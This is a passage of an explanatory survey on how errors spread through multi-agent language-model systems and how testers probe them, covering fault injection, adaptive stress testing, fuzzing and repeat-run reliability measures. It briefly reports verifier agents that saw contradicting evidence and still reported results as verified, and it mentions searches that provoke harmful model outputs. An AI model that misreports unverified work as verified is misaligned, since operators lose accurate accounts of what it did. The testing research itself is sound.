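The flat layout does better because it has an extra link between the worker and the decision agent. When the evidence message to the verifier was lost, the flat layout's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the chain's and 66.6 points higher than the hierarchy's. In 584 runs, the chain failed and the flat layout succeeded, and in none did the reverse happen. When the evidence was altered, the flat layout's success rate was 42.3 points higher than the chain's and 41.3 points higher than the hierarchy's.

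The advantage was under one point for requests and observations, which come earlier. If the worker never receives the request, it produces no evidence, so neither link has anything to carry.

Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the evidence handoff, where the extra link helps. The 53.0% therefore reflects this mixture of faults. If the faults had been spread evenly over the workflow, the flat layout's lead would probably have been much smaller.

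A smaller experiment, with 18 runs per condition, tested how far the protection goes. It added a check that rejected bad evidence and fetched new evidence from the source.

| What the fault damaged | Chain, without and with the check | Flat layout, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| The first evidence message | 0 and 18 successes | 18 and 18 |
| The first message and the replacement | 0 and 0 | 18 and 18 |
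| Every path to the evidence | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Corrupted evidence has to be replaced with a new observation, because sending it again repeats the error. In the refund system, a second decision agent offers no protection against an outdated database if both agents read the same record.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of multi-agent workflow on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. To measure how much a shared source matters, they inserted false information into either the input that all agents share or the input of one agent. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average with the shared error, depending on the model, and by about 2 to 4 with the error at one agent. Some of the difference arises because more agents received the false information, but this also happens in practice when several agents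 rely on one database.

The second path also does little to reduce silent failures. In matched runs with complete detection records, Zhou and colleagues found that 94.6% of runs failed in the chain and 32.1% in the flat layout. Silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of all runs, making up more than half of the remaining failures. A shop that added the second path could see far fewer reported errors but still unknowingly send out almost as many wrong refunds.

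Even so, changing the layout helped much more than changing the model. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,408 faulted cases whose outcomes they knew for all three models and all three layouts. Switching to the flat layout recovered 19.3 to 27.0% of the failures, while switching the model recovered 0.2 to 4.5%. These numbers are lower than the gap between 53.0% and 3.3% would suggest because they come from a separate set of cases. The two changes recovered almost entirely different failures.

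This result makes sense for lost messages, because even a better model cannot use evidence it never receives. It is weaker evidence about incomplete messages, since a sufficiently capable model might notice the gap and ask again. The study included only DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models (9 and 27 billion parameters), and the strongest models available in 2026 might behave differently. Model choice also mattered more in the flat layout, where the evidence had a second path and results ranged from 36.8 to 61.6%.

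### Why the experiments of 2024 ranked the layouts differently

Huang and colleagues found that errors harmed hierarchies of agents least, flat groups more, and chains most. In their experiments, one agent was faulty for the whole run. The researchers either rewrote its instructions so that it made hard-to-spot mistakes or altered the messages it sent. The other agents were not told about the faulty one.

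| | Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Zhou and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | One agent made errors throughout | One message was lost, late, old, incomplete or altered |
| Tasks | Programming, arithmetic, translation, judging texts | Web tasks, software repair, office work |
| "Flat" | Agents that talk with one another as equals | A chain with a second link for the evidence |
| "Hierarchical" | A higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same task | A supervisor that receives evidence from one worker |
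| Result | Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat groups and 23.7% in chains | Success under faults was 3.2% in the hierarchy, 53.0% in the flat layout and 3.3% in the chain |

The two rankings conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues attribute the good result of their hierarchies to the higher-level agent's ability to compare several versions of an answer. The supervisor in the 2026 study had evidence from only one worker. In both studies, the best layout gave the deciding agent another source for what it needed, though the layout had a different name in each.

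The older ranking is also less secure than the three percentages make it look. The paper tested only two systems per layout, and these also differed in their instructions and number of agents. One chain and one flat group did only programming, the task on which faulty agents did the most damage (a 22.6% drop, compared with 4.7% for translation). The paper's conclusion also gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchy under the two ways of introducing errors, and these do not average to 5.5%. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are several generations old.

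Some systems improved when the researchers inserted errors. In one programming task, an agent noticed the inserted error and asked another agent to correct it, and the second agent also fixed an older mistake. The final score alone would not show that the system had already made a mistake before the researchers inserted theirs.

An agent's position can matter as much as the general layout. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected six unreliable agents and one reliable agent in a star, where the central agent exchanges messages with all the others. On questions about whether a request is safe to answer, the agents' final accuracy was 94.3% with the reliable agent in the centre and 34.3% with an unreliable one there. On mathematics problems, the figures were 87.1% and 74.3%. Each task had only ten questions, so the figures are imprecise,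 but a gap of 60 points is hard to attribute to chance alone.

The central agent evidently spreads correct answers as well as errors. More links between agents also spread both, so *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) frames the design problem as whether a given number of agents can be laid out so that the system is reliable in clean runs and still keeps errors from spreading.

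### When one error takes over a group

The errors described so far had one or two chances to reach the next agent, but in a group that talks for several rounds, an agent may encounter the same false claim many times. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a model much like those used for infectious diseases.

An agent *adopts* a false claim when its output states the claim or relies on it. Let β be the chance that a message from one adopting agent makes a reader adopt the claim in the next round, and δ the chance that an agent drops it again. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

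sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))].

The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers agents that newly adopted it. The product over all agents j whose messages agent i reads is the probability that none of them convinces agent i.

Xie and colleagues estimated β = 0.37 for five agents that all read one another. At this value, an agent that hears the claim from one other agent adopts it with probability 37%. The probability rises to 1 − 0.63² = 60% if it hears the claim from two agents, and to 1 − 0.63⁴ = 84% if it hears it from four. The four messages may all stem from the same mistake and so contain no more evidence than one, but they still make adoption much more likely.

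While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that it will spread through the group if

βρ(A) > δ.

A is the table of who reads whom, and its *spectral radius*, ρ(A), is roughly the factor by which messages multiply each round. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 2 for a star with one central agent and four others, because a message from the centre reaches four agents but each of them can pass it back only to one. For the fully connected group, βρ(A) is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above the estimated δ of 0.025. The error would die out only if β were below about 0.006.

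The condition does not work for chains. In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is 0 and the model predicts that the error will eventually fade. Yet the claim reached 92% coverage in the five-agent chain. The formula describes growth over many rounds, but an error can reach the end of a chain if each agent passes it on once. A value below the threshold therefore does not show that a chain like the refund system's will stop an error from spreading.

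The model's close fit to the data is only limited evidence in its favor. To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword and counted an agent as infected if it repeated the codeword exactly, which is quite different from believing a false claim. For each layout, they also fitted the two parameters to only four points on a curve averaged over 20 trials.

The estimates of β range from 0.37 in the fully connected group to 0.92 in the chain, but they should be similar in every layout if β described how easily an agent adopts a claim. They may differ because the model treats each message as a separate chance to convince the agent that receives it. An agent that has rejected a claim from one colleague will probably reject it from the next, so the model would overestimate the effect of repetition. A lower β in the fully connected group would compensate for that.

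Yu and colleagues avoid a single β by measuring how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combining these responses along the workflow. Their predictions ranked the conditions fairly well by how strongly errors spread, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models. A simpler method that related the original error directly to the final output reached 0.36 to 0.58. The two methods were almost equally accurate in predicting the size of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.22 to 0.24 for Yu and colleagues' method and 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler one. Their method therefore seems more useful for finding the weakest arrangement than for estimating how much damage an error will do.

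Xie and colleagues also used a more realistic false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They placed it in the instructions of the first agent in six widely used agent frameworks, with three or four agents each. In five frameworks every agent adopted the claim, and in the sixth an average of 89.2% did. Some groups included a reviewer, but it did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

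This is a severe test, because models are trained to follow their instructions and the claim probably carried more authority there than an ordinary mistake would. The agents may also have had no way to learn that the notice was outdated. That could explain why Yu and colleagues saw such small losses from an error at one agent, since the other agents still had correct information. It could also explain why, in one programming system tested by Huang and colleagues, an added inspector, together with instructions to challenge other agents' work, recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. A reviewer can find many programming errors by reading the code, but can't tell whether a notice about a data source is still true just by reading it.

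In the two star-shaped frameworks, a claim planted at the central agent reached every agent. When the claim was planted at an outer agent, coverage was only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. With four agents, one agent adopting the claim would give 25% coverage, so in many runs the outer agent apparently never used it, perhaps because the central agent did not call on that agent. Coverage is therefore lower for errors planted at outer agents both because they spread less and because they often fail to take hold at all.

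### Why groups rarely recover

The estimates of δ are all close to zero, meaning that agents almost never dropped the codeword once they had used it, since nothing contradicted it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied errors that arose on their own in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through the run and passed through a median of five recorded steps before the failure became visible.

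In 68 of the 95 runs, some message or observation contradicted the error before the run ended. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent in charge saw that the group was repeating work without making progress, then made a new plan based on the same false belief.

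These figures do not show how often agents catch errors in general, because the sample leaves out runs in which they succeeded. A language model did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet checked it against human annotators. In the 88 runs that already had human labels for comparison, the step where the model placed the start of the error was within one step of the decisive mistake 59% of the time. Exact agreement isn't expected, since an error can begin well before the decisive mistake.

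One of their findings does not depend on this annotation. A text search of 58 Magentic-One runs showed that in 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had blocked a call by the agent in charge and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the human annotators blamed a different agent, usually the one that browses the web. Someone who looked for the origin of the failure only in the agents' messages would have repaired the wrong part.

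## Searching for the conditions under which a system fails

In the experiments above, researchers listed the faults before the first run. Such a list can cover single faults but not many of their combinations. Suppose ten kinds of fault can occur at each of the refund system's 20 steps. That makes 200 single faults, 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three. Trying every set of three once on a single task would cost about $10,000 at the price Gupta paid, roughly 0.8 cents per run, and trying every set of four would cost about $500,000.

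The choice of fault list also affects which kinds of failure a test finds. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared faults written by language models with faults generated by a tool from fixed rules, using OpenStack, a widely used cloud platform. The two sets caused visible effects about equally often, in 44 of 79 and 21 of 43 runs respectively. But the model-written faults caused more crashes, while the rule-based faults caused more silent corruption.

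In a search, a program disturbs the system, measures how close it came to failing, and uses the result to choose the next disturbance, instead of working through a list. *CART* (2026) used this method to provoke harmful behaviour in language models, and usually produced higher failure rates than replaying a stored set of test prompts did.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable way in which a system can fail. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, start with a simulator S that contains both the system and its surroundings. At each step t, the simulator is in a state sₜ, and the search chooses a disturbance aₜ, such as a gust of wind or a slow database reply. The set E contains all states that count as failures. The task is to

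maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E.

The search looks for the most probable path that ends in failure. Probability matters because almost any system fails if conditions are bad enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into one's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, so an engineer learns little from finding it.

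The search learns from a *reward*, a number that it tries to make as large as possible over a whole run. Lee and colleagues define three cases:

- If the run ends in a failure, the reward is a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, the reward is −d, where d measures how far the system was from failing.
- At every other step, the reward is log p(aₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability in the current state.

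Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a path of likely disturbances scores higher than a path of unlikely ones. Suppose the refund system pays twice only if the payment confirmation arrives late (probability 5%) and the customer also resubmits the request (2%). If the two events are independent, the path with both has a probability of 0.001 and a score of −6.9, with the bonus set to zero. A path with neither scores about −0.07 before the final penalty. If that penalty were only 5, the harmless path would score −5.07, which is higher than the score for the double payment. The tester therefore has to make the gap between bonus and penalty large enough that any failure scores higher than any harmless run.

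The independence assumed in this example is doubtful, since customers probably resubmit because the confirmation is late. The formula allows for this because the probability of a disturbance can depend on the state. If 30% of customers resubmit after a late confirmation, the path is 15 times as probable as under independence.

For aircraft, d is the distance between them at their closest approach. A refund system has no obvious equivalent, because a double payment either happens or doesn't. Without a useful d, the search can't tell which harmless runs came closer to failure, so it finds its first failure largely by luck.

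### How the search picks disturbances

Lee and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance program that they had only in compiled form, so they could not see its internal state. Their search chose the *seeds* of the simulator's random number generator instead of setting each disturbance directly. A seed is a starting number that fixes everything the generator produces. The same sequence of seeds always gives the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there.

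They used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of seed sequences. Each run has four stages:

1. Starting at the root, the program follows seeds it has tried before. At each point it picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward after that seed, N the number of visits to the point, n the number of times the program has tried the seed there, and c a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials, so that the program doesn't settle too early on the best one so far.
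2. From time to time it adds a new seed. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.
3. After leaving the known part of the tree, it picks seeds at random until the run ends.
4. It adds up the rewards, updates the averages along the path, and stores the path if it is the best so far.

The result is a sequence of seeds that reproduces the failure exactly. Other forms of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) also work. In one experiment in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) trained a control program to choose the disturbances and then drew 1,000 sequences from it.

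### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. A failure was a near-collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew, except when they were following an instruction from ACAS X. The pilots always obeyed, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after any later one.

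The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Random sampling found none within any of the computing times that Lee and colleagues tried. In the remaining 82, either no path led to a near-collision or the search missed one that did, and the results don't show which. The 18% is also not a failure rate. A later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in only 0.017% of almost six million randomly simulated encounters.

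Few of the near-collisions had a single cause. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the pilot started the climb from below the other aircraft. The two were also turning towards each other, which left less time, and one had changed its vertical speed twice before the first warning. A list of single faults would not have included this encounter.

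With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. This figure isn't comparable with the 18, because the starting positions came from a different model and each search had half as many runs. One type of failure is typical of systems with several parts. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and got the same instruction, so they flew towards each other without gaining any vertical distance. A test with two aircraft could not have revealed this. The developers already knew about the problem, but the search found it without any information about how the coordination works.

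### Repeated and unavoidable failures

Corso and colleagues demonstrated two weaknesses of the standard reward using simulated cars at a pedestrian crossing. In a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, the search returned 25 failures, all of the same kind. In each, the front car had stopped well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

This happens because the reward gives the same bonus for every failure. Once the search has found one, it can improve its score only by making the path more probable, and small variations of a known failure are the easiest way to do that. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes the same criticism of failure searches in general.

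Corso and colleagues first added a reward for paths that differ from those already found, measured by the average distance between the positions of the cars and pedestrians. The search then returned 15 failures in which a pedestrian walked up to a car, 6 in which the rear car came too close to the front one, and 4 in which the front car braked too little for a pedestrian. These results are clearly more useful, even though most of the failures were still of the original kind. However, they are no longer simply the most probable failures, because an unusual path can score higher than a likelier one.

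A separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian used a different definition of failure. A collision counted only if the car had broken a set of driving rules for more than a chosen share of the time. The rules, known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, specify minimum distances and how a vehicle must react when the distance becomes too small. Under the standard reward, the car was not to blame in the most common type of collision. Under the new reward, it had behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. In one case it failed to stop for a pedestrian because of noise in its sensors. Improper behaviour in every collision is expected, since the new reward required it, but the experiment shows that such collisions exist and that the search can find them.

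Both remedies are harder to apply to language-model agents. Two refund cases can differ in almost every word and still contain the same mistake, so a tester would have to compare causes instead of texts. *ProbeAgent* (2026) goes in this direction by grouping agents' failures by cause and then describing the error pattern each group shares. Assigning blame requires written rules for what each part should do with the information it has. A decision agent that applies the refund rules correctly to an outdated record has arguably done its job, but the shop may still want the system as a whole to check how old the record is.

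### Two systems under the same disturbances

If another system gets through the same conditions without failing, the failure was avoidable. Lee and colleagues use this idea in *differential adaptive stress testing*, which combines stress testing with parallel operation. Two simulators run side by side with the same seeds and differ only in the system they contain, which is either the system under test or a baseline. The search gets the bonus if the system under test fails and loses the same amount if the baseline fails. Its reward also rises as the system under test comes closer to failing and the baseline stays further from it. As before, the reward also depends on the probabilities of both paths.

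A tester could instead search for failures of one system and replay them on the other. This is simpler, but the tester may spend much of the effort on failures that both systems share.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and kept the ten best paths from each. They found 28 such paths, from 10 encounters. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39 paths, from 22 encounters. They report this as 39% more failures for TCAS, but several paths from one encounter are not independent evidence, so it is better to compare the number of encounters. If both systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would come up about one time in twenty. In ordinary random simulations, ACAS X had 17 to 54% fewer near-collisions, which is much stronger evidence that it is safer.

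The differential search is more useful for showing where the newer system does worse than the older one. ACAS X avoids many unnecessary alarms by warning later than TCAS, but in some encounters with fast-climbing aircraft the warning comes too late. An average over millions of encounters hides this trade-off. Similarly, if a shop replaces its decision agent with a more accurate one, the new agent may fail in cases the old one handled well.

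ACAS X and TCAS face the same conditions only until they give different instructions. After that, the aircraft are in different positions, and the same seed can produce different disturbances. Language-model agents can diverge as early as their first tool call.

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) applies differential testing to such agents, though without this kind of search. It changes only the agent's *skills*, which are packages of instructions the agent can load, and keeps the task, the model and the check of the result the same. If the agent fails with one set of skills and passes with another, the task was evidently solvable. Without a second system to compare, a separate planning program can check whether a task was possible, as in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025). The planners had 30 minutes per case, and if they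 ran out of time, it remained unknown whether the task was possible.

Two runs of the same agent can differ by chance, as Kraishan's clean runs did. If two identical copies of the refund system are each right in 85.5% of cases before checking, and their errors are independent, the first is wrong and the second right in 0.145 × 0.855 = 12.4% of cases. In 1,000 cases, a tester would find about 124 apparent weaknesses in the first copy, even though the copies are identical. A search makes this worse because it keeps the runs with the largest differences. The aircraft simulators avoid the problem because the same seeds always give the same run. With agents, the tester has to repeat both runs before treating a difference as real.

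Matched pairs can also show where a difference between two averages comes from. *Alpha* (2026) tested two robot planners under the same faults in 75 pairs of runs. A scripted planner succeeded in 64% of them and a language model in 44%. All 15 pairs with different results involved the same type of fault, which corrupted the planner's output. The pairs don't establish *Alpha*'s conclusion that the language model has no reasoning weakness under physical disturbances. In the other 60, both planners succeeded or failed together, perhaps because the robot's situation decided the result regardless of the planner.

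### Fuzzing multi-agent systems with FLARE

Multi-agent language-model systems rarely come with a simulator that gives the probability of each disturbance. *Fuzzing* doesn't need one. A fuzzer runs a program many times with automatically varied inputs and looks for misbehaviour. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer also records which behaviours each run reached and concentrates on variations of the runs that reached something new. In *FLARE*, Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) built a coverage-guided fuzzer for systems made with AutoGen, a popular framework for multi-agent applications.

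FLARE needs a specification of correct behaviour, and most of these applications have none. A language model therefore reads the source code, including the instructions to the agents, and writes what each agent should do, how it should use its tools, which agents depend on which, and when the work should end. Human reviewers judged 61 of 64 parts of these specifications correct. However, a specification drawn from the code also copies its mistakes. If the refund system's instructions allowed returns for 40 days when the shop's policy is 14, FLARE would treat 40 as correct.

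It measures coverage in two ways. Coverage *within* agents is the share of listed behaviours that have occurred in the runs. The list contains each agent's tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour: producing no valid output for three turns in a row, continuing after the work is done, and drifting from the assigned task. Coverage *between* agents is the share of permitted speaking orders that have occurred. In an application that makes short videos, for example, a script writer goes first and a director last. If the voice actor and the graphic designer may work in either order, there are two permitted orders. If the developer has fixed the order, there is only one, and a single normal run gives full coverage between agents.

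To vary a run, FLARE switches one agent to a different model or changes its *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words. If the agents talk freely, FLARE can also change their initial order. The task stays the same, since a different task would need a different specification. Two more language-model agents then examine the logs. One reports violations of the specification, and the other reviews the reports.

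In 16 small applications of 80 to 550 lines of code, FLARE reported 56 failures specific to agents and 5 crashes. (The paper's introduction gives 61 and 5, apparently counting the crashes twice.) Of the agent-specific failures, 25 concerned an agent's task, 16 its tools, 11 ending the work and 4 the speaking order. One agent, instructed to analyse property listings in Rome, processed data for Milan instead. In the video application, the director had to produce the video and then end the work, but a setting prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the system got stuck in a loop.

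Three older fuzzers found between two and six crashes each, but they could detect only crashes because they had no specification to compare the runs with. The comparison shows the value of a good oracle but gives little evidence about whether the coverage guidance helps.

Another result casts some doubt on the guidance. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro as the model inside FLARE, the number of agent-specific failures it found rose from 56 to 67, while coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6% between agents and from 91.4% to 81.6% within them. The number of failures found may therefore depend more on which model judges the logs than on how many behaviours the runs reach. Hui and colleagues attribute the increase to Gemini's better reasoning, but they give no error rate for the verdicts, so some of the additional failures could be false alarms.

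### What a search loses without probabilities

FLARE does not assign probabilities to its variations. It can show that an application fails when one agent runs on another model at a high temperature, but not whether anyone would run it that way. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most probable failure, and estimating the overall probability of failure. Only the first is possible without a probability model of the disturbances.

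A tester then cannot rank failures by how urgently they need repair. Counting the failures of each kind does not solve this, because the counts reflect where the search spent its time. *CART* gives this warning about its own results.

The tester also loses an upper limit on the probability of other failures. Koren and colleagues point out that if the search has found the most probable failure, every other failure is at most as probable. This limit holds only if the search did not get stuck on a less probable failure, which they acknowledge can happen, and it applies to each path separately. If the most probable path has a probability of 0.001, fifty others just below it could still add up to almost 5%.

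A tester who knows how often a condition occurs in real use can estimate the failures it causes there from unrealistic test runs, a technique called *importance sampling*. Suppose outdated records occur in 1% of real cases, and the tester includes them in half of 1,000 test runs. Each failure with an outdated record then counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. If 300 of those 500 runs fail, outdated records cause failures in about 300 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.6% of real cases. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that estimating the probability of failure also finds individual failures and the most likely one.

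The shop could get some of the probabilities from its logs, which show how often the database is slow or a message arrives late. It would be much harder to estimate how likely customers are to phrase a request in a particular way, or how likely a model is to misread it. Even a probability model based on a lot of data can be wrong. The aircraft simulator overstated the probability of sudden, aggressive manoeuvres because it left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful. Roughly sorting disturbances into those that occur daily, those that occur monthly and those that have not yet occurred would help the shop decide what to repair first.

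### How much the tester knows

Adaptive stress testing can work with only control over the seeds, whereas FLARE reads the source code. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) measured how much testers' knowledge of a system can change a result. The first of their detector's three layers compares files with a list of known signatures. With the same detector in both tests, this layer stopped about 75% of the samples designed to evade detection when the testers did not take the signatures into account, and about 25% when they knew the signatures and avoided them.

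The two figures measure robustness to different things, accidents and deliberate exploitation, so neither is the layer's true robustness. Accidents such as a slow database don't depend on the checker's rules, so a tester who doesn't know those rules can imitate them fairly well. But a customer who has worked out that the checker examines only refunds above 100 euros will ask for 99, and only a tester who knows the rule can be sure of trying that. Testing with knowledge of the rules matters most where people gain from making the system fail, as they do with refunds.

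The tester's knowledge also grows during a search. A program that receives a measure of how close each run came to failing gradually locates the system's weaknesses, even without access to the code. A result of "no failures found" therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of runs and the feedback the search received after each one.

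## Repeating the same run many times

A tester who finds a failure usually wants to reproduce it. The aircraft simulators allowed this, but most systems built on language models do not. Even Kraishan's undisturbed runs often ended in different states. To measure this variation, the tester runs the unchanged system several times on each task from the same starting state and counts the successes.

### Why an unchanged system gives different results

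A language model computes a score for every word it could write next. At a temperature above zero, it picks among these words partly at random, so repeated runs can differ. At temperature zero, it always picks the word with the highest score, so repeated runs should in theory be identical.

In practice, repeated runs at temperature zero can differ because of rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server typically processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This rarely affects the text, but if two words have almost the same score, rounding can change which one scores higher. Rabanser and colleagues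 list such effects among the reasons why agents still vary at temperature zero.

A difference of one word matters more in an agent's run than in a short answer, because the agent's later steps build on it. If the refund system's lookup agent searches for "headphones" in one run and "wireless headphones" in another, it may find two different orders. With a 2% chance at each step of departing from the course of an earlier run, only about 36% of runs (0.98⁵⁰) would still follow that course after 50 steps. Many departures are harmless, since an agent can often reach the same result another way, but a longer task has more steps where a harmful one can occur.

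The environment also varies. Web pages load at different speeds, and search engines reorder their results. In some tests, a second language model simulates the customer, and its wording can change from run to run.

### pass@k and pass^k

To estimate pass@k and pass^k for a task with n runs and c successes, the tester considers every possible way of choosing k of the n runs. The share of these selections that contain only successes estimates pass^k, and the share that contain at least one success estimates pass@k:

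pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is 0 if b is larger than a. The tester needs at least k runs per task and averages the results over all tasks.

Suppose the refund system gets one case right in four of five runs. The five runs form ten pairs. Six pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6, and every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

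Raising the observed success rate to the power of k, which here gives 0.8² = 0.64, overstates pass^k on average. For a task that succeeds half the time, the true pass^2 is 25%, but squaring the success rate observed in five runs gives 30% on average.

An estimate that starts from the average over all tasks can be off by much more. For example, two systems might both succeed 80% of the time. The *variable system* has a 0.8 chance of solving each task, while the *fixed system* always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest.

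| | Variable system | Fixed system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 0.8⁵ = 33% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

These are the two extremes. Any other system with an average of 80% has a pass^5 between 33% and 80%, and the tester can't determine the exact figure from the average alone.

The fixed system makes its mistakes on the same cases every time, which is an advantage for the online shop. If those cases all involve split deliveries, the shop can send them to an employee. However, the shop needs an oracle to find them, because repeated runs give the same wrong answer. The variable system's mistakes can affect any customer, and customers can exploit them. If the system approves an unjustified refund request 20% of the time, a customer who submits one five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of at least one approval.

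### Outcome consistency

The last row of the table shows *outcome consistency*, a measure that Rabanser and colleagues use. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the system's chance of success on a task. A task contributes 0 if the system succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. The variable system therefore scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 and the fixed system scores 1. A system that fails every task in every run also scores 1, so the measure means little without the accuracy.

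Rabanser and colleagues estimate p from the success rate in five runs, which makes the result too high on average. The variable system would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and a system that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0.2 instead of 0. On average this doesn't change the ranking of the models, since all of them had five runs. But ten runs per task would give lower values for the same agents.

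*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a recent example of why accuracy matters here. Its agents had to work out the equations behind simulated systems by running experiments on them. The two strongest agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, repeated 20 of the systems. A further run had the same outcome as the first in 78% of cases, an outcome consistency of 0.56 (twice the agreement, minus 1). Two weaker agents repeated all 80 systems, and a further run matched the first in 88% of cases.

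The weaker agents solved only about a fifth of the systems, so their runs often agreed because both failed, which makes these agents seem more dependable. If each agent were equally likely to solve every system, two runs would agree about 67% of the time for the weaker pair and 51% for the stronger pair. Actual agreement was well above these levels for both pairs, by a slightly larger margin for the stronger pair. The simulated measurement noise also changed between runs, so part of the disagreement may come from the data the agents received.

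### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, simulated airline customers ask for bookings, changes and refunds, and the final state of the database determines whether the agent succeeded. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

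Each agent attempted every task five times without any disturbance. The researchers then disturbed the tasks in three ways:

- GPT-4o reworded each task five times to resemble hasty typing, with abbreviations, fragments and small mistakes.
- Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault.
- The tools used different field names and formats for dates and numbers.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the logs and judged whether the agent had broken any rules. From all this, the researchers computed twelve measures:

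| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and need similar time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faults, changed formats or rewordings, each divided by undisturbed accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (*calibration*), whether successes get higher confidence than failures (*discrimination*), and the average squared gap between confidence and result (the *Brier score*, subtracted from 1) |
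| Safety | The share of tasks without a violation, and how serious the violations are when they occur |

An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, or the reverse. An agent that reports 80% confidence for every refund and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but an employee can't use its ratings to decide which refunds to check.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but serious harm. In their working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) recommend similar measures for banks but would keep them separate. They ask institutions to set a minimum for each measure before testing, and to run more repetitions where results vary or mistakes have serious consequences. This approach seems better for decisions about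 a particular system, since good calibration doesn't make up for handling customers' refunds inconsistently.

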